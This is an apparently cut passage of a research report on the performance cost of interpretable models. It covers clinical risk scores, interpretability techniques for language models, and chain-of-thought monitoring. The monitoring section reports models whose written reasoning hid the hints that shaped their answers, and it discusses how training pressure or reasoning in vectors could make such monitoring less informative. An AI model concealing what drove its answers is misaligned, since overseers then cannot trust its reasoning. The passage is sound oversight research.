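The review is a limited guide to current methods. The typical study had 1,250 patients and 19 possible variables, and 22 of the 26 studies that used neural networks used only one hidden layer. Some researchers argue that machine learning needs hundreds of variables to show its advantage. In the 23 comparisons with more than 100 variables, the median difference was close to zero, but all 23 were at high risk of bias, so the review could not settle the question. In addition, 79 percent of the studies did not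 address calibration.

Newer comparisons include much larger datasets. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of heart surgery, lists a study of 227,087 British patients in which learned models predicted death in hospital with an AUC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.82 for the established formula, EuroSCORE II, using the same kind of information. In a French study of 165,640 patients, a transformer reached 0.834, also ahead of EuroSCORE II. Neither study tested its models on patients from outside the original database. With so many patients, a shortage of data is unlikely to explain why the British gain was small.

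In stroke care, *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reviewed models that predict which patients will fare badly even after doctors reopen a blocked artery. Regression models had an average AUC of 0.83 and learned models 0.81. The learned models varied far more, from 0.65 to 0.98, which the reviewers attribute to small samples and overfitting. These figures come from different groups of patients, so they are better evidence of how much results vary than of which method predicts better.

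### Images and signals

Christodoulou and colleagues left out models that read individual images or signals, and the evidence for those models is very different. A points table cannot take an X-ray as input, so someone has to describe the image first, which loses most of its detail. In 2019, researchers at the Mayo Clinic trained a network to detect a weakly pumping heart from an ordinary electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The network had an AUC of 0.93 on a task that doctors had not thought possible from that recording. Such a network adds a new measurement without replacing any score, and a legible score could use its output as an item.

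### A learned rival to MELD

In 2018, Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues presented a serious learned competitor to MELD called OPOM, the Optimized Prediction of Mortality. It estimates the chance that a patient will die or become too ill for a transplant within three months. According to *Smart match*, they used about 1.6 million observations to build a decision tree. A simulation of the American allocation system with 6,139 transplants, roughly a year's worth at the time, projected 418 fewer deaths under OPOM than under MELD.

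That is a far larger benefit than the 20 deaths a year MELD 3.0 was expected to prevent, although the two estimates used different methods and compared against different versions of MELD. The transplant network nevertheless adopted MELD 3.0, which was developed three years after OPOM. Dale and colleagues explain the choice by saying that MELD 3.0 can be verified and applied generally, and that its formula is easy to understand. They add that only its developers had validated OPOM, and that its complexity limited its transparency.

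A doctor could in principle follow one patient's path through the tree, but checking whether the whole tree treats patients fairly is much harder. *Smart match* lists race and waiting time among OPOM's inputs. Liver policy had already moved away from rewarding waiting time. The use of race has been disputed for kidneys, where an American index rated organs from Black donors as riskier. Removing race from that index lowered its AUC only from 0.640 to 0.639.

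The evidence for other alternatives to MELD is weaker. *The applications of artificial intelligence in liver transplantation* reports that several neural networks beat MELD by 0.05 to 0.16 in AUC, but the studies had small samples or did not test the models on outside data. One Iranian study of two learned models included only nine deaths. Another study, of 64 patients, produced a score with an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.61 for MELD. The score combined routine blood tests with grip strength and muscle mass, so the gain may have come from these added measurements, which a formula like MELD could also include.

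### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. In 2018 Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff. It was a penalised logistic regression, which is a weighted sum of inputs, trained with a penalty on large weights. Its form was simple, but unlike MELD, it was proprietary.

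In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found that the model worked poorly across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, with an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays that involved sepsis, or 67 percent. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those, about one in eight, involved sepsis.

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference to how Epic defined the outcome. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that test by using signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. The Michigan researchers excluded risk scores calculated after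 a clinician had intervened.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, uses boosted trees and lets each hospital system adjust it to its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits. The old version had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new one did better at every site. The table gives the new version's results when each site set its alert level to catch 60 percent of cases.

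| Health system | Alert level (0 to 100) | AUC | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

Most alerts are still false because sepsis is rare. Among 10,000 patients at Michigan, about 410 develop it, and the model flags 246 of them. It also wrongly flags 17 percent of the other 9,590, or about 1,630 people. The alert levels also show that a score of 30 means something different at each hospital. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a score of 60 does not mean a 60 percent risk. At the hospitals studied, the alert level that best balanced missed cases and false alarms was 9. The model's AUC there was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94,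 depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis was used.

Epic changed the definition of sepsis, the inputs and the training data as well as the algorithm, so the improvement between versions doesn't show how much accuracy was lost by using a legible model. The first version's failure also shows that a simple mathematical form is not a safeguard if the target is wrong and outsiders can't inspect the model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's other prediction tools also did worse in outside tests than in the company's own reports.

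### How a readable model exposed a dangerous pattern

A study of pneumonia patients in the 1990s shows what inspecting a model can add to testing it. Researchers compared ways to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. A neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. A separate system learned readable rules from the same data, and those rules revealed that it rated asthma patients as low-risk. It did so because hospitals had treated these patients more aggressively.

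The researchers decided against using the neural network. It had probably learned the same pattern, and they could have corrected for asthma, but they worried that it might have learned similar patterns that no rule had revealed. Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, returned to the problem with colleagues in 2015. They used an additive model, which has one readable curve per variable and is the kind some lenders now use. It matched the network's accuracy, and its curves showed the asthma effect. They also showed a lower risk for patients with a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason.

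Testing accuracy on old records would not have revealed this fault, because the prediction was correct for patients who got the extra care. Using the prediction to withhold that care would have been dangerous. Editing the asthma term in the finished model was also more reliable than deleting asthma from the data before training, because the model could have learned the same pattern from related facts, such as an inhaler prescription.

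Someone still has to know enough medicine to recognise a suspicious curve. Legibility also helps less when the outcome a model is trained to predict is poorly recorded, as it was for Epic's first sepsis model. Someone reading that model's weights might have noticed that it counted antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis, but not that the billing codes used to label patients were a poor record of who had it.

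### What American device law exempts

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016, Congress exempted certain software that advises health professionals. The agency explains its reading of the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and replaced with a new version on 29 January. As the FDA (2026) describes them, the conditions are that the software:

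1. does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern such as a heart trace
2. works from ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single laboratory result
3. supports a professional's judgement without replacing or directing it
4. lets the professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The fourth condition is less demanding than a requirement for legible models. The FDA recommends a plain-language summary of the method, the data behind it and the validation results, along with relevant facts about the patient. It lists machine learning among the methods a developer might summarise. An opaque model could therefore meet the condition if it is well documented, and even a simple formula might fail if its source is not named.

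Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition whatever model it uses. The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry has no time to review the basis for a recommendation and is more likely to follow it uncritically, a tendency called automation bias. A sepsis alarm therefore counts as a device even if it runs on three handwritten rules. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the only evidence the FDA cites on automation bias is a 2004 aeronautics article. Covington, another law firm, notes that the guidance doesn't define "time-critical" or directly address AI.

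The FDA's 2026 guidance is more lenient towards risk scores than the 2022 version. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the 2022 version treated any software that gave a risk score for a specific disease as failing the third condition. The FDA has now dropped that statement. It does not intend to enforce device rules against, for example, software that predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It still regulates the same software if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours or adds genetic data with no established relevance. This is an enforcement choice, which the FDA could reverse.

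Opaque tools that read images can't use the exemption, so their makers apply for authorisation as devices. They must show either that the tool is as safe and effective as one already on the market or, for a new type, that its benefits outweigh its risks. Neither route requires a readable model. In 2018, the FDA authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs without a doctor interpreting them. In the trial before authorisation, the system found about 87 percent of cases and cleared about 90 percent of people without the disease. The agency has since authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them in radiology.

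From January 2025, a separate federal programme that certifies electronic health records required certified products to let users see 31 facts about each predictive tool the developer supplied, such as its purpose, training data and tests for validity and fairness. The requirement covered models that learn relationships from data, which could include both logistic regressions and neural networks, but it did not restrict which kind of model developers could use. In December 2025, the government proposed removing the requirement.

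### Why the scores have lasted

Device law does not explain well why simple scores have survived. MELD and CHA₂DS₂-VASc were in use before Congress created the exemption, and the strict 2022 guidance did not extend it to disease risk scores. The FDA had a separate policy of leaving simple medical calculators alone, which may have helped a little. But Epic's model spread to hundreds of hospitals even though the 2022 guidance already classed software for time-critical decisions as a device. Similar scores have also lasted in countries where the FDA has no authority.

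Clinical guidelines are a stronger reason that clinicians still use simple risk scores. *Opportunities and Challenges of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Primary Prevention* notes that British guidelines recommend the heart-risk score QRISK3, American ones have recommended the Pooled Cohort Equations, and European ones SCORE. All three use conventional statistics. A doctor who follows the recommended score can defend a decision to prescribe, while one who prefers a more accurate model has to justify both the model and the level of risk at which to treat. Guideline committees can also replace a score with another of the same type. In 2023, the American Heart Association published PREVENT, a successor to the Pooled Cohort Equations that is also a set of equations.

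Clinical trials give established scores another advantage. ROCKET AF, one of the large trials that introduced newer anticoagulants, enrolled patients who had an earlier stroke or at least two other risk factors on CHADS₂, the forerunner of CHA₂DS₂-VASc. Doctors therefore know that treatment helps patients selected by such a score. A learned model might select different patients, and even if it predicted their strokes more accurately, nobody would have tested whether the drug helped them as much.

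Ease of use at the bedside explains less of the continued use of simple scores than it seems to. Clinicians can work out CHA₂DS₂-VASc by hand, but almost nobody does that with MELD 3.0 or QRISK3. Simple inputs are still useful when a computer does the arithmetic. Epic's newer model is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and Wong and colleagues had to exclude 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases for that reason.

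Small gains in accuracy probably best explain why scores like EuroSCORE II survive, since a learned model adds only about 0.01 to the AUC. A hospital would have to validate the new model, connect it to its records and retrain staff for a benefit few patients would notice. Small gains can't explain the survival of MELD, because the projected benefit of its learned rival was large. Its role in allocating donor livers is a better explanation. Giving a liver to one patient means another goes without, and patients, surgeons and regulators who did not build the rule have to accept it. This is the clearest case in medicine where legibility itself helped a score survive.

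Sepsis prediction had none of these supports. No allocation rule depended on Epic's first model, and Epic alone owned it, so the company could replace the regression with boosted trees in a software update. Even so, in August 2025, three years after the new version came out, 95 health care organisations were using it and more than 100 still used the old one.

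## What interpretability costs in language models

Unlike credit scorecards and clinical scores, a language model does not start from inputs that people have named. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through dozens of layers. Training determines what the numbers represent. Researchers who want legible components have to train them into the model or recover them afterwards. Their estimates of the interpretability tax range from almost nothing to a thousandfold increase in compute, depending largely on how much of the model they try to explain.

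### Why neurons are hard to read

Each transformer layer has two main parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP then processes each token's numbers with thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and passes it through an activation function, a fixed curve that usually lets high values through and suppresses low ones.

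Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so they are not natural legible components. One neuron in a small language model was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which features (recognisable properties of the text) overlap so that a network can store more of them than it has neurons. For example, two neurons could store three features.

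| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can test for A by multiplying the two neurons' values by A's own pattern, (1, 0), and adding the results. The test gives 1 if only A is present and −0.5 if only B or C is, and the network can set negative results to zero. The same method works for B and C. But if A and B occur together, the tests for A and B each give only 0.5. When features are rare, they seldom occur together, so the network can represent a third feature with only occasional errors. However, a person looking at neuron 1 would see it respond to all three features.

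Superposition also gives a reason to expect that making a network interpretable will limit how many features it can represent at a given size. If two neurons represent three features, a designer who forced each neuron to represent only one would have to drop the third feature or add another neuron.

### A different activation function

At the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage superposition by changing the activation function. Their softmax linear unit (SoLU) is

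SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x),

where x is the list of values in a layer's neurons. Softmax turns the list into positive shares that add up to 1 and gives the largest values by far the largest shares. With four neurons, (4, 0, 0, 0) stays at about (4, 0, 0, 0), while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature that occupies one neuron keeps nearly all its strength, but one spread evenly over four loses three quarters.

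The researchers measured performance by loss, the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next). Lower loss is better, and a loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5 percent. With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary models that were 30 to 50 percent smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so with the same training text, the SoLU models used about 1.4 to 2 times as much compute as ordinary models of equal performance.

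The researchers removed this penalty by adding a normalisation step after SoLU to rescale the layer's output to a standard size. They trained models with 10 million to 50 billion parameters, and each performed like an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size. Training slowed by less than 1 percent.

To test legibility, some of the paper's authors spent a minute or two on each neuron, looking at passages that activated it strongly. They didn't know which model the neuron came from, and they marked it interpretable if one rule or category explained at least 80 percent of its strongest responses. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the interpretable share from about 35 to 60 percent. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it raised the share only from 33 to 42 percent.

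The percentages for the largest model each come from 60 neurons, so the gain amounts to about 5 neurons and could easily be chance. The drop from 60 percent in the smaller SoLU models to 42 percent is harder to attribute to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that larger models may have neurons for more sophisticated ideas, which take longer than two minutes to recognise.

The normalisation step also hid some features. It can enlarge a spread-out pattern that SoLU had shrunk, so later layers can still use the pattern. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responded to "left" and "right", especially in phrases about parts of the body. The neuron's weaker responses were to unrelated text much more often after normalisation than before it. He knew which examples came from which stage, so this check was less rigorous than the main test.

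So performance recovered when the network could use superposition again, and some features became harder to find than in an ordinary model. The researchers also later lost confidence in the two-minute test, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when it responds strongly and several others when it responds weakly. SoLU is good evidence that two models can perform equally well and differ in how many neurons look legible, but poor evidence that a model can be fully legible without performing worse.

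### Setting most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, removed most of the connections between neurons. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a feature across many others, and a person can follow the connections that are left.

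The models learned from Python code that other language models had written, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. The researchers then created 20 small tasks that required a model to choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that still reached a loss of 0.15, which means a typical probability of 86 percent for the right answer. They froze every other part at its average value.

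These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model with the same loss on its training data. When the researchers disabled a circuit and left the rest of the model intact, the model did much worse at the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One early neuron responds to either kind of opening mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the text is about to end, an attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

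A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages that signal over all the text so far, and predicts two brackets if the average is high enough. From this circuit, the researchers correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the full model close nested lists with too few brackets. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

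The legible sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits designed for solid blocks can do about 16 times as many operations per second as the rest of the chip.

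With a fixed number of nonzero weights, a wider model had lower loss and smaller circuits, because the same number of connections could be placed in more positions. Making a model of fixed size sparser gave smaller circuits but higher loss. Training for longer generally lowered the loss but made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

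The explanations are also limited in scope. The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day interpreting each by hand. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, plus more than a thousand through parts left out of the simplified account. Some of these connections may matter in other situations. On harder tasks, several concepts still shared the same parts.

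*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the evidence from circuits to single weights. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models. This strengthens the case that sparse training produces legible parts, but it doesn't reduce the compute that sparse training requires.

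The sparse models contain one part that was legible by design, a table that scores every possible next token based on the token before it. Gao and colleagues added it so that the network would not have to memorise common token pairs, and it improved the loss. As in Stockfish, a simple table could take over a routine part of the work.

### Forcing predictions through named concepts

A concept-bottleneck model has a layer near its output in which many units have names. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes a design in which an otherwise ordinary transformer first processes the text. A concept module then estimates how strongly each concept is present, from 0 to 1, and uses only these estimates to choose the next token.

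The score for each possible token is a sum,

score = Σ activation of concept × effect of that concept on the token.

Suppose "court" gets 0.9 × 2.0 from the concept "legal", 0.4 × 1.5 from "sport" and 0.1 × (−0.5) from "politeness". Its score is 1.8 + 0.6 − 0.05 = 2.35. If a user switches off "legal", the score falls to 0.55. The sum has the same form as a scorecard, and a reader can see how much each concept contributed.

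The module learns its named concepts from labels on passages, since labelling every token would be far more work. If p is the estimated probability that a concept applies to a token, then

probability for the passage = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)….

Estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for three tokens give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.78. Training compares this value with the label and adjusts each token's estimate.

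People can't name in advance every concept a language model needs, so the module has a second group of concepts that are discovered during training. This group learns to reproduce the part of the transformer's output that the named concepts don't capture. A separate penalty discourages overlap between the two groups.

Guide Labs, which developed the design, compared models with and without the module at three sizes, using both models that generate one token at a time and diffusion models, which fill in masked text. It trained both versions on the same data, and their average accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks was almost the same throughout training. Ismail and colleagues say the module imposes a "fixed tax", because the two versions improved at similar rates as compute increased.

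The company then released an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model beat LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B on average across seven benchmarks with less training compute, and came within range of models trained with 2 to 10 times as much. This is weaker evidence than the matched pairs about how interpretability affects performance, because the other models had different training data. LLaMA 2 also dates from 2023, so beating it doesn't show that the design can compete with current frontier models.

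Steerling-8B has about 33,000 named concepts, about 100,000 discovered ones, and a residual pathway for everything else. Guide Labs reports that concepts contribute over 84 percent of each token's score. Removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks.

But the 84 percent includes both named and discovered concepts, so more than 16 percent of the contribution may bypass the named ones. Someone still has to work out what each discovered concept means. Even a named concept may carry extra information, because the network can use the difference between activations of 0.6 and 0.7 to encode something unrelated to the name.

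The module also explains only the last step. A reader can see that "legal" raised the score for "court", but the transformer that computed how strongly "legal" applied is as opaque as any other. Guide Labs uses a post-hoc method to estimate which words in the prompt activated a concept.

A low tax is not a general property of bottleneck designs, as Mack, Tou and colleagues' multiple of 8 to 14 shows.

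### A dictionary of features added after training

A sparse autoencoder leaves the language model unchanged and tries to recover its features afterwards. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild the numbers at one point in the model from a large dictionary of patterns:

rebuilt numbers = constant + a₁ × pattern 1 + a₂ × pattern 2 + …

For any one token, nearly all the activations a₁, a₂ and so on must be zero. In the invented example with two neurons, a dictionary with three patterns could recover A, B and C, although neither neuron alone represents any of them. People or other models then label each pattern by looking at the text that activates it.

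The rebuilt numbers never exactly match the originals. Researchers measure how much the errors matter by replacing the original numbers with the rebuilt ones and running the remaining layers to finish the prediction. The resulting loss is called the replacement loss.

Researchers often measure how well a dictionary stands in for a layer by the share of the loss recovered. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 7.0 if they knock out the layer and to 2.1 if they use the dictionary in its place. The dictionary recovers (7.0 − 2.1) / (7.0 − 2.0), or 98 percent. Knocking out a whole layer is an undemanding comparison, so 98 percent doesn't mean the dictionary is nearly perfect.

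Converting the rise in loss into training compute gives a better sense of its size. In 2020, OpenAI researchers fitted a scaling curve for language models in which loss is proportional to

1 / compute^0.05.

Raising the loss from 2.0 to 2.1 then has the same effect as dividing the training compute by

(2.1 / 2.0)^(1/0.05) = 1.05^20 = 2.65.

The dictionary that recovered 98 percent of the loss made the model perform as if it had been trained with less than 40 percent of its compute.

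The compute multiple depends on which curve is used. A 2022 curve from DeepMind includes a minimum loss of 1.69 that training cannot remove, and the loss above that minimum shrinks in proportion to 1 / compute^0.154. On that curve, the same rise takes the removable loss from 0.31 to 0.41, which is equivalent to dividing compute by (0.41 / 0.31)^(1/0.154), or about 6. A compute multiple is hard to interpret without knowing which curve it came from, especially for strong models whose loss is already close to the minimum.

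The best-known result of this kind is from 2024, when OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When the dictionary's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. OpenAI thought mapping all of a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features.

That tenfold figure measures how much the dictionary left unexplained at one point in the network. The original GPT-4 can still run without the dictionary and avoid this loss. Running the legible version would reduce performance, and replacing several layers would let the errors build up.

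Knowing a model's features also doesn't show how the model combines them. Gao and colleagues note that earlier circuits built from dictionary features needed thousands of parts and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a model's behaviour. Researchers later traced simpler circuits in commercial models, but they left some of the attention unexplained and had to repeat the tracing for each prompt.

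The dictionary may not always be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary MLP neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as dictionary features can. Neurons are already part of the model, so using them avoids the errors that come from rebuilding a layer. A short list of neurons can be enough to account for a behaviour, but someone must still interpret each neuron, which may not have one clear meaning.

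### The four methods compared

Under the same conversion, Guide Labs' small, constant offset in loss could still mean a noticeable increase in training compute. On the 2020 curve, a loss only 1 percent higher is equivalent to dividing compute by 1.01^20, or about 1.22.

| Method | Performance gap | Compute multiple | What the explanation covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU with normalisation | No clear gap up to 50 billion parameters | About 1 | A likely meaning for 60% of neurons, or 42% in the largest model; other features stay hidden |
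| Weight-sparse training | Grows as more weights become zero | 100 to 1,000 | Almost every step of a few simple tasks |
| Concept module (Guide Labs) | Small in matched comparisons | Constant according to Guide Labs, which gives no single figure | The last step, partly through concepts that nobody named |
| Sparse autoencoder on GPT-4 | None in normal use; higher loss if it replaces the original numbers | About 10, as a measure of what it misses | Most of the information at one point in the network |

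The methods with little or no cost leave most of the computation unexplained, while the one that explains a computation from beginning to end costs at least 100 times as much. These results come from four separate experiments on different models, so they can't establish how cost rises as explanations become more complete. But they show that a low cost means little unless we also know how much of the model has become legible.

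### Reasons to expect the cost to fall

Sparse training is at an early stage, and some of its waste looks avoidable. For example, Gao and colleagues' training method leaves many neurons permanently inactive and makes little use of software designed for sparse matrices. They expect considerable improvement, but think scattered connections can never be as efficient as solid blocks on any hardware.

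Sparsity can also save compute, as in the many current models that divide a layer into experts and run only a few of them for each token. Researchers who reduced each expert to a single neuron without an activation function found that, at equal compute, the resulting models predicted text better than standard ones and had more legible circuits. If this holds at larger scale, developers would have a commercial reason to adopt a more legible design.

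Guide Labs' results suggest that legibility need not decline as models grow. In its tests, larger models detected named concepts about as reliably as smaller ones, and in the larger models those concepts overlapped less with the rest of the representation. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues report a small, fixed offset for their design, which suggests the same.

Interpretability may also come to require less human labour. Having a researcher spend a day on each simple circuit would be impractical for a large model, but AI systems could do much of the work. Gao and colleagues expect sparse circuits to help by giving these systems simpler parts to describe.

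### Reasons to expect it to grow

If superposition is useful, a model that has learned more has more features to pack together, and separating them should reduce performance more. The SoLU experiments fit this prediction. Before the researchers added normalisation, the larger models lost more performance, and with normalisation, the largest model had fewer neurons that evaluators could interpret. This evidence comes from one family of models in 2022, but the newer designs have not been tested at a scale large enough to overturn it. Guide Labs' largest model has 8 billion parameters, and its matched comparisons used multiple-choice tests that are easy for current frontier models.

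More capable models also do things that are harder to explain. Closing a quotation mark has a short correct procedure, but nobody knows whether writing a legal argument or finding a flaw in a proof has one. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, and accept that some may have no simple description. In that case, extra compute would not make the model legible. Elhage and colleagues similarly argue that in models like GPT-3, which have millions of neurons, a correct label for every neuron would still not give a person an overall picture.

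Whether developers would pay for interpretability depends heavily on how much it multiplies the cost of training. For a $100 million training run, multiplying the cost by 1.22 adds $22 million, by 10 adds $900 million, and by 100 adds $9.9 billion. Elhage and colleagues doubted that companies would spend even millions more on a model that performed equally well, however much easier it was to interpret.

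The evidence that the penalty for interpretability is falling comes mainly from partial explanations, while the evidence that it is rising comes from attempts to explain more. Both forecasts could therefore be right. The penalty for using named concepts near the output may stay acceptable at any model size, while the penalty for fully explaining a frontier model grows as the model improves.

Gao and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require a complete account of the model. They trained small sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal numbers. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. A second test, on the ends of lines of code, had a weaker effect. For a frontier model, they suggest training a bridged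 sparse model only on a narrow range of behaviour that matters for safety, such as deception or refusing requests.

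## Written reasoning as a legible part of language models

Developers now rely more on reading a frontier model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before it answers, than on tracing its circuits to detect misbehaviour. The chain of thought is in ordinary language, so people can read it without a dictionary of features. Developers adopted chain of thought because it improved answers, and the newest models can do much more without it than earlier models could.

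### How written steps extend a computation

A language model produces one token at a time. After each token, software adds it to the text so far and runs the model on the longer text. Asked for 23 × 17, a model might write

23 × 10 = 230. 23 × 7 = 161. 230 + 161 = 391.

When the model reaches the last sum, 230 and 161 are already in its input, so it only has to add them. A reader can check each line. If the model had written 151 instead of 161, the reader could find the error and see why the answer was 381.

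Writing helps because information moves through a transformer's layers in one direction, so an early layer can't use what a later layer computes. A 60-layer model that answers immediately can carry out at most 60 steps in sequence. Each written token goes back in at the first layer, so a model that writes 20 tokens can carry out up to 1,200. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025), the OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak gives the limit on steps per token as a main reason the text is informative, since on a hard enough problem the model has to put some of its reasoning into words.

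Written reasoning was developed to improve models' answers, not as an audit tool. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google put a few worked solutions in the prompt, which raised their largest model's accuracy on school maths problems from 18 to 57 percent. OpenAI later trained o1, released in preview in September 2024, with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and the model learned to write longer and more useful reasoning.

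OpenAI saw early on that written reasoning was useful for monitoring. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company tries to reward models only for their results, not their reasoning. Training then gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad plan. OpenAI also hid o1-preview's reasoning from users, mainly because showing it would eventually create pressure to make it presentable.

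OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded written reasoning while training several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.3 mini. It found no clear loss of legibility, though its analyses could have missed subtler effects. The company still expects that enough of this grading would make the reasoning text less informative.

### Necessary text and truthful text

A chain of thought is necessary if the model would fail without it, and faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer. A model that has memorised the answer to 23 × 17 may write out correct steps that played no part in its answer. Another model may need every step, yet its chain of thought may leave out the influence of a note in the prompt that suggested 391.

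Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested when models need written reasoning by making them answer immediately. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses 43 benchmarks and compares each model's success rate with the time people typically need for the same questions. A model's time horizon is the human completion time at which its success rate falls to 50 percent. GPT-5.5's was about three minutes, and the time horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Models often don't need written reasoning for tasks shorter than their time horizon, but they usually fail without it on much longer tasks.

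A follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, estimates that the horizon of OpenAI's next flagship is probably 15 to 40 minutes. At one doubling a year, that increase would have taken two to four years. The researchers' earlier median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028. The new estimate is rough, with a full range from 8 minutes to an hour, because much of the test was too easy for Astra. It scored at least 98 percent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5. Some of its largest gains were on puzzles that require many steps in sequence, where written reasoning should matter most.

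In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer, and looked at cases where the hint made the model switch to the suggested answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. In the rest, the models justified the suggested answer as if they had reached it from the question alone.

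These figures come from models of early 2025, and the hints were easy to use. A model can adopt a professor's answer without any intermediate steps, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. When the evaluation group METR later repeated the experiment with clues that were hard to decode, the models almost always wrote about them. The text is therefore more likely to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. If so, as models' time horizon without writing grows, the text may be an afterthought on more problems.

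### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Choosing a word discards most of what a language model has computed. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the last layer produces a vector of 768 numbers. The model converts this vector into a probability for each of about 50,000 tokens, and the software selects one. That choice carries at most 16 bits of information (log₂ 50,000 is 15.6), far less than the vector could.

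Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (December 2024). When the model reaches a special marker, it starts using its last-layer vector directly as the next input, without converting it to a word. After a set number of vectors, a second marker returns the model to ordinary text.

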